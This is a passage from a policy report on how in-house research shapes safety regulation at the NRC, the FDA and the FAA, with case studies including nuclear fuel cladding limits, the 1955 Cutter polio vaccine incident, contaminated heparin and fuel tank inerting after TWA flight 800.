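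The Argonne researchers found that cladding that has absorbed hydrogen becomes brittle after less reaction with steam than the rule allowed, so a tube could meet the legal limit and still crack. The researchers also found that some alloys lose their protective oxide layer if they stay hot in steam for too long, and then absorb hydrogen rapidly. The NRC published the main results in 2008.

In 2014 the agency proposed a new rule, section 50.46c of its regulations, which would have set stricter limits for cladding with more hydrogen and required tests for the loss of the oxide layer. The staff sent the commissioners a draft final version in 2016, but the commissioners still had not adopted it several years later. The research office had found a weakness in an existing rule but could not make the Commission act.

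NRC staff had reviewed the operating reactors and concluded that they had enough margin, partly because their actual fuel was less vulnerable than the worst case, so the delay did not necessarily leave plants unsafe. The staff's conclusion also made the rule less urgent, which may explain the delay just as well as industry resistance does. Still, the NRC finished the change that gave companies more room but not the one that would have reduced it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the 1973 rules are a counterexample, since cladding experiments led to a lower temperature limit. But the contrast suggests that a finding against the industry needs more political support to become a rule than a finding in its favor.

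### What outside reviewers found

In March 1979, three months after LOFT's first nuclear test, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had the worst accident in an American commercial reactor. Cooling water escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open, not through a large broken pipe. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

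The research program had concentrated on a different accident. The AEC had excluded discussion of the likelihood and causes of a pipe break from the cooling hearings, because the proposed rule assumed that the break had already happened. This made the hearings manageable, but it also kept attention on a rare event and away from smaller leaks and human error. By 1975 a study commissioned by the AEC and led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen had identified both smaller leaks and human error as major sources of risk.

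President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident. According to *Seventies*, it found "a number of inadequacies" in the NRC and proposed restructuring the agency. It also called for more study of small leaks, multiple failures and human mistakes, and for research on poorly understood accidents. The research office could act on some of this quickly because it had a test reactor, LOFT, whose later tests included small breaks and losses of power.

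The office was slower to study how people use equipment. In 1986, seven years after the accident, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found "virtually no human factors research" in the office's annual budget. Such research examines, for example, whether operators can tell from a control panel that a valve is open. The committee's report, *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, took the gap as a sign that something was seriously wrong with how the NRC set priorities.

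The committee was just as critical of how the agency used its research. The research and licensing offices exchanged memos, signed off on each other's documents and distributed reports, but worked together "merely formally". The licensing staff complained that researchers did little to combine their results or explain why they mattered. The research office wrote summary letters to do this, but apparently the licensing staff either did not read them or did not find them useful. Staff at the national laboratories also complained about the lack of coordination, and the two offices' turf battles confused companies.

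Part of the problem was a loss of expertise. After the NRC merged its research and standards-writing offices in the early 1980s, managers from the standards side gradually took over research posts, and fewer senior staff had done research themselves. The merger was supposed to help turn findings into rules, but the committee thought it had let "regulatory formalism" displace technical skill. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that an organization needs its own experts to make good use of outside research. However, the committee relied on what people told it and did not measure the quality of the NRC's decisions.

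The committee recommended hiring managers with recent research experience and considering whether to separate the two functions again. It also wanted researchers and licensing staff to meet at least weekly, and licensing staff to respect researchers as technical critics. The 1988 cooling rule, which was already in preparation, shows that the offices could cooperate when they had a specific rule to write. The committee worried about the rest of the program, where no such deadline forced them to talk.

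Many of the same problems remained 12 years later. In a 1998 review published by the NRC, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the licensing and inspection offices often did not depend on research to do their jobs. The agency therefore risked burdening companies unnecessarily in some areas and allowing too little safety in others. User need requests did not capture everything those offices needed, and the research office relied mainly on its managers' intuition to predict future questions. The committee wanted a planning process that weighed long-term benefits as well as immediate requests and identified in advance which industry proposals the staff could not yet evaluate.

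The advantage of a user need request is that someone has already said they want the answer. The weakness is that licensing staff tend to ask about the applications they are already reviewing. They are unlikely to request a study showing that an established method is wrong, or one on a type of accident that no applicant has raised. The neglect of human factors before 1986 was a gap of this kind.

By 2021 the advisers were much more positive. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Biennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* (2021) concluded that the research met the agency's current needs and was preparing it for new reactor designs. The office now had a branch for human factors and a separate program of "future focused" projects that could start without a request. One project examined digital twins, which are computer models of a particular machine or plant. The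 advisers called this program an asset and wanted to make it permanent. They also recommended giving some user need requests a fixed end date, so that staff would have to justify continuing projects that had met their original aims.

The advisers' judgment deserves some caution because their committee belongs to the NRC and uses its research when reviewing applications, so it is closer to the program than the National Research Council was. They also reported that staff shortages had delayed several projects, including a study of a plant's full risk to the public. The office had lost a source of data when Norway closed the Halden reactor, where researchers from many countries had tested fuel under operating conditions, and the advisers worried about gaps in the evidence on new fuels designed to survive accidents better. American facilities were no substitute, since the 1986 committee had already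 described plans to close all of the country's large experimental facilities for existing commercial reactors. The NRC owns no laboratories, so it depends on facilities that others can close.

### A smaller agency

The NRC's 2026 reorganization keeps the research office serving the whole agency rather than placing it inside one of the new licensing divisions. The NRC says it will rank research projects by their expected contribution to "critical licensing and oversight projects". It also expects the office to grow in size and role because of its new training duties, which include an apprenticeship program for reactor staff. But the research budget is shrinking, so more of the office's staff may teach and fewer may direct experiments.

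Training could help with the problem the 1986 committee identified, because future reviewers would meet researchers early in their careers. The new way of ranking projects is riskier. It should keep research relevant to decisions, but it favors questions from current applicants over problems that nobody has yet raised, which the future focused program was supposed to make room for. The planned shift toward work by the Department of Energy's laboratories would save money but make the research somewhat less independent, because the department promotes new reactors, as the AEC did. The department's work can still provide a real check if NRC staff choose the tests and examine the raw data, but if they only read its conclusions, they may repeat its mistakes.

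That makes the number and experience of the NRC's own staff especially important. *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The figure covers the whole agency and does not show how many worked in research. But retirees tend to be the most experienced staff, and the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

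A 2024 law gave the NRC powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had given $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed to finish the reorganization and a tool for forecasting which skills the agency would lack. They have postponed the tool several times and now expect to complete it by the end of 2026.

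## Reviewers who run laboratories: the Food and Drug Administration

The NRC's researchers and license reviewers work in separate offices, which have often struggled to cooperate. The part of the FDA that regulates vaccines gives both jobs to the same people, whom it calls *researcher-reviewers*. One of them might grow whooping cough bacteria in the morning and read a company's account of how it makes a whooping cough vaccine in the afternoon.

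The FDA's reviewers who also run laboratories work at the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), which regulates *biological products* such as vaccines, blood, and treatments made of living cells or genes. According to the FDA's *Science & Research (Biologics)*, this model of combining review with research is more than 75 years old, so it predates the FDA's responsibility for vaccines, which belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) until 1972.

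### How the model works

FDA's *CBER's Research Scientists* puts the center's research staff at about 450, most of them in groups led by 65 principal investigators. Wilson (2016) estimated in *Visioning CBER Research in 2025* that researcher-reviewers made up about 20% of the center's staff. They spend up to about half of their time on reviews, according to Elkins in *Overview of CBER Research Programs*. The rest is available for research, at least when there is no backlog of applications.

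Researcher-reviewers mainly check how a company makes its product and tests its quality. Physicians, statisticians and toxicologists on the same review team judge the trials and the animal studies. So if running a laboratory improves reviews, the benefit should appear mostly in decisions about manufacturing. These decisions matter a great deal for biological products, because a small change in how a company grows or kills a virus can make a vaccine useless or dangerous.

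The scientists propose their own projects, whereas much of the NRC's research begins with a request from its licensing staff. Managers review each project every year, and outside experts visit every four years to judge each investigator's work, according to Merkel's *Overview of CBER Research*. After the consulting firm McKinsey studied the program in 2015, the center also set research goals for all its offices. Under Wilson's plan, FDA scientists would rate all new projects and a quarter of existing ones each year as high, medium or low priority, to advise managers, who would not have to follow the ratings.

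Scientists who choose their own projects can more easily study a problem that no applicant has raised, but they may also choose what interests them over what the agency needs. FDA's *Review of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) Research Programs* (2017), written by outside members of FDA advisory committees, found that individual branches and offices set most priorities and that it was unclear how those priorities related to the needs of the whole center.

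The agency argues that people who use a technique can better judge a company's data from it, and that the chance to do research attracts scientists who could earn more in industry. Reviewing also helps the research, because a reviewer sees confidential applications from many companies and may notice several of them struggling with the same problem. The center can then work on that problem and publish the solution.

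The center had such an opportunity with the Zika virus, when its blood laboratories prepared a reference standard, a sample containing a known amount of the virus's genetic material. Manufacturers used it to check whether their tests for donated blood could detect the virus. The 2017 reviewers counted this work among the laboratories' most notable achievements.

The reviewers also warned the vaccine office not to hold back a company's new technique merely because FDA investigators could not carry it out themselves. Cohen and Levinthal's point about shared knowledge applies here, since a laboratory may make its staff better judges of familiar methods but more suspicious of unfamiliar ones.

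### Separate research for ordinary drugs

The FDA's drug center mostly separates reviewing from research. Its Division of Applied Regulatory Science develops data and tools for problems that reviewers encounter, according to the FDA's *CDER’s Regulatory Science Program Areas*. Other groups study manufacturing and safety monitoring. Fees from generic drug makers support research on comparing their products with the originals.

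Since 2018 the office that reviews new drugs has also had its own research program. FDA's *The Office of New Drugs' Efforts to Expand Regulatory Science Research* reports that most ideas come from reviewers who cannot judge a drug because of a gap in knowledge. They rarely have time to do the study themselves, so outside investigators or young research fellows help. One project collects heart recordings from children because reviewers found them hard to interpret when judging drugs for dangerous heart rhythms.

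FDA research projects prompted by an application resemble the NRC's user need requests. The question is relevant, but a project takes three to four years, usually too long to help with the application that prompted it. Some of the outside investigators come from industry. A reviewer who also does research can sometimes answer a question from experience on the day it comes up, but only if the center happens to employ someone who works on that subject.

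### The polio vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was the model's hardest early test. Manufacturers grew the three types of poliovirus and treated them with formaldehyde, which was supposed to leave them unable to infect anyone but still able to provoke immunity. The government's Laboratory of Biologics Control, then part of NIH, tested the resulting vaccine.

For the 1954 field trial, no vaccine could be given to children until the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government laboratory had all tested it. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots failed the government laboratory's safety tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The organizers postponed the trial for four weeks to investigate. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who later analyzed the trial's results for the organizers, found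 no sign that the vaccine had caused paralysis.

Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, continued to test vaccine for the planned commercial launch. Infinite Women's *Bernice Eddy*, a short online biography, reports that vaccine from Cutter Laboratories of California gave a test monkey polio in August 1954. Paul Offit reports in his 2005 history of the episode that three of six Cutter lots contained live virus. He writes that Eddy told her laboratory's chief, William Workman, but that her warning did not reach the advisers who recommended licensing.

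The Public Health Service's chronology does not include any such result. According to the chronology, the laboratory fully tested six production lots before licensing and found no live virus. The two accounts are compatible because manufacturers began submitting their first production lots only in January 1955, so Eddy's finding would have been a warning about Cutter's process rather than a failed test of the vaccine that children later received. But the Public Health Service was describing its own conduct and had reason to leave the episode out.

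On April 12, 1955, Francis announced that the field trial had succeeded, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day. It released most lots after reading the companies' records. The laboratory had finished testing about half the lots for live virus in tissue culture (cells grown in glass) and had finished monkey tests on only six.

Two weeks later, children who had received Cutter's vaccine began to develop polio, often in the injected arm or leg. By late May, investigators had counted 69 cases among about 409,000 recipients, or 17 per 100,000, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 for the other manufacturers' vaccines. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President About the Polio Vaccine Situation* gives later estimates of about 200,000 people infected, 164 paralyzed and 10 dead.

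The government laboratory had lacked some crucial information because companies had to submit records only for the lots they wanted to sell, not the ones they had thrown away. Investigators learned after the outbreak that vaccine quite often still contained live virus when the formaldehyde treatment should have finished. This gap in the records was a very simple form of information capture, and it required no intent to deceive. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's book, also blames a process that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

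Testing the finished product could not make up for this, because live virus may be rare enough to escape a sample. If live particles lie scattered at random through a lot at an average of *c* per cubic centimeter, the chance that a sample of *v* cubic centimeters contains none is

*e*^(−*cv*).

If a lot contains one live virus particle per 1,000 cubic centimeters, a laboratory that tests 500 cubic centimeters has a 61% chance of finding none. In April 1955 an average lot was about 260,000 cubic centimeters and a dose was one cubic centimeter, so about 260 people would receive live virus from a lot that had probably passed the test. The laboratory would need to test about 3,000 cubic centimeters to have a 95% chance of detecting the virus.

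The Public Health Service drew much the same lesson. It required larger, more uniform samples and testing at two stages of manufacture, and it sent scientists into the factories. It also turned the laboratory into a separate Division of Biologics Standards within NIH, with more staff and a mandate to research vaccine control. The new division would rarely just repeat companies' tests, which the Public Health Service thought added little to safety. Its scientists would mainly study what the tests could detect and how to improve them.

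In 1954 three laboratories checked every lot of the polio vaccine and it caused no detectable harm, while in 1955 officials relied mostly on paperwork and the vaccine paralyzed children. Independent testing probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison is rough. The 1954 trial used vaccine only from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, and neither company's vaccine showed a clear excess of cases in 1955 either.

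Around 1960 Eddy found that extracts of the monkey kidney cells used to grow poliovirus caused tumors in hamsters. Her superiors played down the finding and took her off vaccine testing. Other scientists soon identified a monkey virus, SV40, as the cause, and from 1961 the government required new polio vaccine to be free of it, although it did not recall existing stocks. Later studies have not established that the contaminated vaccine caused cancer in people. Still, the regulator's managers had twice failed to act promptly on unwelcome evidence from their own laboratory.

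### The move to the FDA

Another scientist inside the division, J. Anthony Morris, helped to end its independence. Morris, a virologist, doubted that influenza vaccines worked as well as officials claimed, and he complained that his superiors had obstructed his research. In 1971 he and a lawyer, James Turner, took their criticisms to Senator Abraham Ribicoff. GAO reported in March 1972 that the division had released batches of influenza vaccine that its own tests had shown to be weaker than its standards required.

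That July the government moved the division to the FDA, where it became the Bureau of Biologics. The FDA already had to ensure that ordinary drugs were both safe and effective, and it had more experience with enforcement. The division's scientists kept their laboratories and continued to review applications, so the move mainly changed its management and legal duties.

The influenza case is evidence against the idea that laboratory knowledge is enough. In the Cutter case, the regulator knew too little about what was happening in the factories, but it released influenza vaccine lots even though its own measurements showed the problem. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that manufacturers caused the releases before calling this capture. Officials may instead have trusted the companies' results more than their own or wanted to avoid a shortage.

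### A contaminant that passed the official test

The case of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows what a laboratory can do after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers extract heparin from pig intestines, and doctors use it in kidney dialysis and heart surgery. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients suffered sudden drops in blood pressure and severe breathing trouble soon after receiving it. Hospital staff and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention traced many of the reactions to heparin sold by Baxter, which recalled it. The raw material came from a plant in China that the FDA had never inspected, partly because the agency had confused it with another plant.

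The official test measured how much a sample slowed the clotting of blood plasma. The suspect heparin passed because it contained a cheaper substance that also slows clotting. If the FDA had repeated the same test, however carefully, it would have made the same mistake as the company.

FDA chemists and outside scientists therefore looked at the sample's structure as well as its effect. They used two methods:

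- *Capillary electrophoresis* pulls molecules through a very thin tube with an electric field. Differences in size and charge make them travel at different speeds, and the suspect samples produced a signal that pure heparin did not.
- *Nuclear magnetic resonance* (NMR) places a sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies that its atoms absorb. One group of atoms in heparin absorbs at about 2.04 on the chemists' scale, and the suspect samples had an extra signal at about 2.15.

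The FDA published both methods on March 6, 2008, so that manufacturers and foreign regulators could screen their stocks. Within two weeks it announced that the contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a substance found in animal cartilage. It accounted for up to about a third of some samples. It does not occur naturally in heparin, which suggests that somebody added it to save money.

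Outside scientists did much of this work, including some from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the Ronzoni Institute in Milan and the drug company Momenta. Two papers that April, co-written by FDA scientists, described the contaminant's structure and explained patients' reactions. In human plasma, the contaminant activated a chain of enzymes that releases bradykinin, which widens blood vessels. It also lowered blood pressure in pigs.

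The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets American drug standards, added NMR and capillary electrophoresis to its official requirements for heparin in June 2008. In October 2009 it replaced electrophoresis with a chromatography test, which separates substances as they pass through a column. It also replaced the clotting test with one that measures heparin's effect on a particular clotting enzyme. Manufacturers now have to show what their heparin contains as well as how it affects clotting.

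In 2010, GAO credited the FDA with a response to heparin contamination that helped protect the public, but found that the agency had lacked adequate safeguards for working with outside scientists, some of whom had ties to heparin companies. The FDA could publish a screening method quickly because its chemists understood the problem. It still needed outside experts, and because the field was so small, many of them also worked with industry.

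### A better test for dangerous heart rhythms

The FDA had more time to plan its research on drugs that disturb the heartbeat. After each beat, heart muscle cells reset electrically, partly by letting potassium out through a channel called hERG. A drug that blocks this channel delays the reset, and the delay appears on a heart recording as a longer *QT interval*. Occasionally the delay sets off torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that can kill. Several drugs left the market for this reason, including the allergy medicine terfenadine.

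Since 2005, international guidelines had called for companies to test new drugs for hERG blocking in the laboratory and for QT changes in people. These tests catch most dangerous drugs but also flag some safe ones. For example, the blood pressure drug verapamil blocks hERG but very rarely causes torsade, because it also reduces the flow of calcium into the cell, which offsets the delay. Companies had reason to abandon useful drugs that failed the hERG test.

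In 2013 the FDA, industry groups and academic scientists began the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). Researchers measure how strongly a drug blocks several channels, then enter the results in a computer model of a human heart cell. The model adds up six of the electric currents that flow across the cell's surface during one beat:

*qNet* = ∫ (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*₆) d*t*,

where each *I* is one current and the integral runs over the whole beat. A drug that makes *qNet* smaller leaves the cell with less capacity to reset, so the model rates it as more dangerous. Verapamil's effect on calcium makes up for its effect on potassium, and its rating stays low.

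The scientists used 28 drugs that heart specialists had already sorted into low, intermediate and high risk, calibrating the model on 12 and then testing it on the other 16. The FDA's Division of Applied Regulatory Science did much of the modeling, starting from a heart cell model by academics at Washington University in St. Louis. It also ran trials in volunteers to see whether heart recordings could distinguish drugs that block only hERG from those that block several channels. Companies and contract laboratories supplied many of the channel measurements.

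The guidelines changed only in part. In 2022 international regulators allowed companies to combine laboratory results with early human data, which can sometimes spare them a dedicated QT trial. The new guidance explains how to validate a computer model of risk but does not require companies to use CiPA's model.

This mostly reduces the burden on companies, as the NRC's 1988 cooling rule did, and industry helped plan it. The scientists still guarded somewhat against bias by publishing their methods and testing the model on drugs they had not used to calibrate it. But 28 drugs is a small sample, and the specialists' risk categories relied partly on judgment. FDA scientists who helped build the model may also be slow to see its faults when a company relies on it.

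FDA research has also led to stricter rules. Toxicology studies by the agency's scientists contributed to its conclusion that brominated vegetable oil, an additive in some soft drinks, was no longer safe. In July 2024, the FDA withdrew permission for its use in food.

### Do research scientists make better reviewers?

Outside experts have usually praised the research and worried about its resources. The Subcommittee on Science and Technology's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk*, written for the agency's Science Board in 2007, concluded that the FDA could not fulfill its mission because its scientific base had eroded, its scientific workforce lacked capacity, and its computer systems were out of date. The subcommittee blamed years in which the agency's duties had grown much faster than its resources. It reported at about the time the first heparin reactions occurred. The subcommittee's chair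 was an executive at Eli Lilly, so at least part of the regulated industry wanted a scientifically stronger FDA.

The 2017 review of the biologics center was much more favorable. It called the researcher-reviewer model "extraordinarily effective" and noted that others had recommended it to the rest of the FDA. But it found that research was likely to be among the first things to suffer when reviewers had to handle urgent applications or an epidemic. The panel suggested "protected time" for research, sabbaticals in academic laboratories and enough money to travel to conferences.

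The 2017 panel relied on teleconferences, a one-day visit, presentations and interviews with the center's staff, and three of its 13 members worked for drug companies. McKinsey's earlier finding that the model improved both review and research also came largely from interviews. These sources can show that scientists value the arrangement and do respected work. But neither the praise nor the criticism came from measuring decisions, so the sources can't show how often a researcher-reviewer finds a manufacturing fault that another reviewer would miss.

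No published study appears to have compared research-active reviewers with others on the speed or quality of their decisions. A useful study would compare how the two groups handled similar applications, including the faults they found, the time they took, and later recalls. The center may give its hardest applications to its best scientists, which would make them look slow in a simple comparison.

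An opportunity for such a study came in 2003, when the FDA moved the review of many biological medicines, including antibodies, from its biologics center to its drug center. A former division director at the biologics center had warned that reviews could take longer if staff did less research, according to Pink Sheet's *CBER/CDER Reorganization Will Lengthen Reviews, Ex-FDAer Warns HHS*. But any change in speed would be hard to attribute to the research, because some researcher-reviewers moved with the products and kept their laboratories, and rising user fees were paying for more review staff at the same time.

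### After the 2025 cuts

In October 2024, shortly before the cuts began, the FDA moved the laboratories that test medical products to the Office of the Chief Scientist, which also runs the toxicology center. These laboratories examined 4,397 samples in fiscal year 2024 and supported 54 drug inspections. Smaller laboratories at four international mail centers tested more than 1,200 samples, and three-quarters of the parcels did not comply with the rules.

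On April 1, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services began dismissing about 3,500 FDA employees. It had promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but that distinction fits the drug center better than the biologics center, where a researcher-reviewer might keep a job but lose the support staff who keep the laboratory running. The dismissals also reached laboratory scientists, and within weeks the agency asked some of them to return. Peter Marks, who had led the biologics center since 2016, had resigned under pressure a few days before the dismissals began.

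The FDA's research spending fell in fiscal year 2025, but the figure covers every center, so it does not show how much laboratory time researcher-reviewers lost. The agency still lists about 450 research scientists at its biologics center, though that number may predate the cuts, since the publication counts listed with it are for 2023. If reviewers are covering for colleagues who left, research time is probably falling faster than the number of scientists, as the 2017 panel feared.

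The toxicology center would change more under the proposed move to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA could still ask for studies, as the NRC asks the national laboratories, but another agency would set the budget and employ the scientists.

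## Developing tests and proving fixes: the Federal Aviation Administration

At the FDA's biologics center, one person may both run a laboratory and review applications. The FAA separates these jobs. Its main laboratory, the William J. Hughes Technical Center, is near Atlantic City, New Jersey, while the engineers who oversee Boeing's airliners work near Seattle. The center's tests have led to safer cabins, cargo holds and fuel tanks, but they apparently played no part in the approval of the software that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

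### A laboratory built for air traffic control

A history by the FAA (2022) traces the center to 1958, when a federal board chose a Navy air station from more than 1,800 proposed sites. The board wanted a place to test air traffic control equipment and did not plan to certify aircraft there. For two decades the staff worked in leaky Second World War buildings, and one study found that travel between them wasted 100 work-years a year.

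The center survived several attempts to close it. A private pilots' association lobbied for closure in 1963, arguing that the center produced too little. In 1974 an FAA review team calculated that moving its work to Oklahoma City would save $66 million over ten years, and the agency's head favored the move. Local residents and a new congressman, William Hughes, campaigned against it, and the Transportation Secretary kept the center in New Jersey. When consultants raised the idea again in 1997, the state's politicians again defended the center. Its most determined defenders cared at least as much about local jobs as about its research, and none of the attempts to close it looks like an effort by aircraft makers to silence it.

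From 2004 the center reported to the FAA's air traffic organization, and from 2011 to the office modernizing air traffic control, neither of which certifies aircraft. The center has influenced aircraft design mostly through its work on fire.

### Fire tests that became rules

In 1980 the center finished a fire test building with a 40-foot ceiling, large enough for researchers to burn pools of fuel beside a real fuselage. The FAA's *Full-Scale Fire Test Facility, Building 275* describes it as the largest government-run facility of its kind in the country. Researchers there have measured heat, smoke and toxic gases inside a Boeing 707 and a 132-foot DC-10 fuselage, and estimated how long passengers in each part of the cabin could survive.

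Their work on seats shows how such research becomes a rule. In the early 1980s the researchers fitted out an old military cargo plane like an airliner cabin and burned jet fuel outside an open door to simulate the fire after a survivable crash. The foam in the seats helped the fire reach *flashover*, when hot gas under the ceiling ignites almost everything at once. Wrapping the foam in a thin fire-resistant layer delayed flashover by 40 seconds or more. That is a long time in an evacuation, since manufacturers have to show that everyone can leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds.

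Seat makers could not test every new cushion in a full-scale cabin fire, so the FAA also needed a cheaper laboratory test that predicted the results. Under the rule it issued in October 1984, a laboratory aims a burner at sample seats for two minutes, and the samples must lose no more than 10% of their weight on average. Airlines had three years to change about 650,000 seats. A 1986 rule added a laboratory test for wall and ceiling panels, which limits how much heat a sample gives off as it burns. A company can run such tests itself without much risk of information capture, because government researchers chose what to measure and checked it against full-scale fires.

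The center later tested lithium-ion batteries. Cargo holds on passenger aircraft carry halon, a gas that suppresses flames. In 2014 and 2015 the researchers found that overheating batteries could release enough flammable gas to cause an explosion even with halon in the hold. In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, banned shipments of these batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft.

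### A fix that burned

Full-scale testing can also stop a bad rule. In a crash, fuel from a torn wing breaks into a fine mist that ignites easily. In the early 1980s the FAA was preparing to require a polymer additive that keeps the fuel in larger drops. The additive had worked well in smaller tests.

On December 1, 1984, the FAA and NASA crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 full of treated fuel onto a dry lake bed in California. They had placed steel cutters on the ground to tear open the wings. The left wing hit first, the aircraft swung sideways, and a cutter sliced into an engine. Fire engulfed the aircraft, and firefighters needed more than an hour to put it out. The FAA abandoned its plan to require the treated fuel.

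The aircraft did not hit the ground as planned. Supporters of the additive could argue that this made the test unfair, but real crashes are uncontrolled too. The test cost about $12 million, far less than treating the country's jet fuel with an additive that might not work. The result also suited airlines and fuel suppliers, who would have paid for the additive, but anyone could watch the film of the fire, so it would be hard to blame the decision on industry pressure.

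### Why a nearly empty tank can explode

On July 17, 1996, a Boeing 747 flying as TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that vapor in the center fuel tank had ignited. It could not determine the ignition source with certainty.

An explosion needs fuel vapor, oxygen and a source of ignition. At sea level, vapor from ordinary jet fuel burns only between about 100°F and 175°F, because the fuel gives off too little vapor below that range and too much above it. At 30,000 feet, where the air pressure is lower, the range falls to about 60°F to 120°F. On many airliners the center tank sits between the wings, above air-conditioning equipment that heats it. A nearly empty tank has less liquid to keep it cool and a large space for vapor and air.

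The FAA had always assumed that fuel tanks would sometimes contain explosive vapor, so its rules concentrated on preventing sparks. The NTSB called this approach "fundamentally flawed" because nobody could find every possible spark. The evidence supported the NTSB. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) describes a manufacturer that had submitted an analysis putting the chance of a spark at one in a billion per flight hour. A stricter review of the same aircraft models found about 80 unsafe conditions.

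The alternative was *inerting*, which means pumping nitrogen into the space above the fuel to dilute the oxygen until the vapor cannot burn. Defense Daily's *Hunt for ignition sources does not eliminate dangerous vapors* describes a liquid nitrogen system that the FAA demonstrated on a DC-9 in 1970, and a 1983 Boeing patent for separating nitrogen from air on board. But no rule required airlines to have such a system, and they had little reason to pay for one.

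### Two verdicts against inerting

In 1998 the FAA asked a working group of its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which outside parties advise on rules, to study explosive vapor in fuel tanks. Representatives of the American and European manufacturers' associations led the group, according to the committee's chart *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group* (1998). The group found that center tanks on some fleets contained explosive vapor up to 30% of the time, compared with about 2% to 6% for wing tanks. It recommended a limit of 7% of the time for new designs but judged changes to existing aircraft impractical. According to FlightGlobal, the group estimated that adding inert gas to tanks on the ground would cost $3 billion and ventilating the space beneath them $3.5 billion over ten years. Lopez, a journalist, reported that only one committee member, the consumer advocate Paul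 Hudson, opposed the report.

A second working group studied only inerting and in 2001 advised against any rule. *Inert gas fuel system too expensive*, a Reuters story copied to a pilots' forum, reports the group's cost estimate as $10 billion to $21 billion between 2005 and 2020. Hudson questioned the figure and asked whether the industry had too much influence over the group. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) lists airlines and manufacturers among the bodies that submitted it, but also unions, the FAA, European regulators and NADA/F, a group for air crash victims' families. NADA/F later filed a dissent.

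This was closer to information capture than to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The companies knew best what modifying their aircraft would cost, and most of the estimates depended on their knowledge. The estimates could have been too high without anyone lying, because a company asked to estimate the cost of a device it doesn't want has no reason to look hard for a cheap version. The group did recommend more research, which the FAA had already begun.

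### A smaller system

The center's fire researchers first asked how low the oxygen in a fuel tank had to be to prevent an explosion. Military designers had set a limit of 9% to protect tanks from enemy fire, and the FAA's own guidance used 10%, but sparks from faulty wiring carry much less energy than a shell. *Special Conditions* (2005), which the FAA issued for the Boeing 747's system, reports that the agency's tests found 12% to be low enough at sea level.

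Those few percentage points made a large difference. If incoming gas mixes evenly with the air in a tank, the percentage of oxygen left is

*O* = *n* + (21 − *n*)*e*^(−*V*/*T*),

where *n* is the percentage of oxygen in the incoming gas, *V* is the volume pumped in and *T* is the volume of the tank. The researchers' system could produce a slow flow of purer gas, with about 5% oxygen, or a faster flow with about 11%. The table applies the formula to the 289-cubic-foot center tank of an Airbus A320.

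| Oxygen limit | Gas needed, at 5% oxygen | Can gas with 11% oxygen reach the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (military) | 401 cubic feet | No |
| 10% (earlier FAA guidance) | 336 cubic feet | No |
| 12% (FAA tests) | 239 cubic feet | Yes |

The last column matters most when an aircraft descends. As outside air pressure rises, air flows into the tank through its vents, bringing in oxygen. The system then has to deliver a lot of gas quickly, and the faster, less pure flow is useful only if the limit is above 11%. According to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, raising the limit from 10% to 12% halved the size of the system and made it commercially viable.

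The researchers also eliminated the heavy air compressor that earlier designs needed by using some of the compressed air that an airliner's engines already supply to the cabin. The new system forced this air through bundles of hollow fibers, whose walls let oxygen escape more easily than nitrogen, and sent the nitrogen-rich remainder to the tank. The whole test system weighed 165 pounds, according to *FAA On-Board Inert Gas Generation (OBIGG) System Description* (Morrison, 2003). The FAA estimated that installing a system in an existing aircraft would cost $140,000 to $225,000.

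Cavage and Morrison's *Development and Testing of the FAA Simplified Fuel Tank Inerting System* describes trials in a grounded 747, an A320 supplied by Airbus, and the 747 that NASA used to carry the space shuttle. The A320 flights tested switching between two flows. In *Flight-Testing of the FAA Onboard Inert Gas Generation System on an Airbus A320*, Burns, Cavage and colleagues (2004) found that a single bundle of fibers kept the tank below 12% oxygen for the whole flight, but that oxygen rose to 15% without the fast flow. The gas mixed evenly, as the formula assumes. The system used more engine air in cruise than expected, which would burn more fuel, and the researchers wanted further work on its air use.

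Once there was a working prototype, critics could no longer assume that no practical system existed. The FAA shared the design with companies from May 2002, and that November Boeing applied to install a version in the 747.

### From prototype to rule

The FAA proposed a rule in 2005 and adopted it in July 2008. Existing airliners with heated center tanks had to either limit the presence of explosive vapor to an average of no more than 3% of the time or protect the tank against an explosion in some other way, such as with foam. Companies could choose the method. The rule covered about 2,700 existing Airbus and Boeing aircraft and about 2,300 future ones. Airlines had until at least the end of 2016, two decades after the accident, to finish the work.

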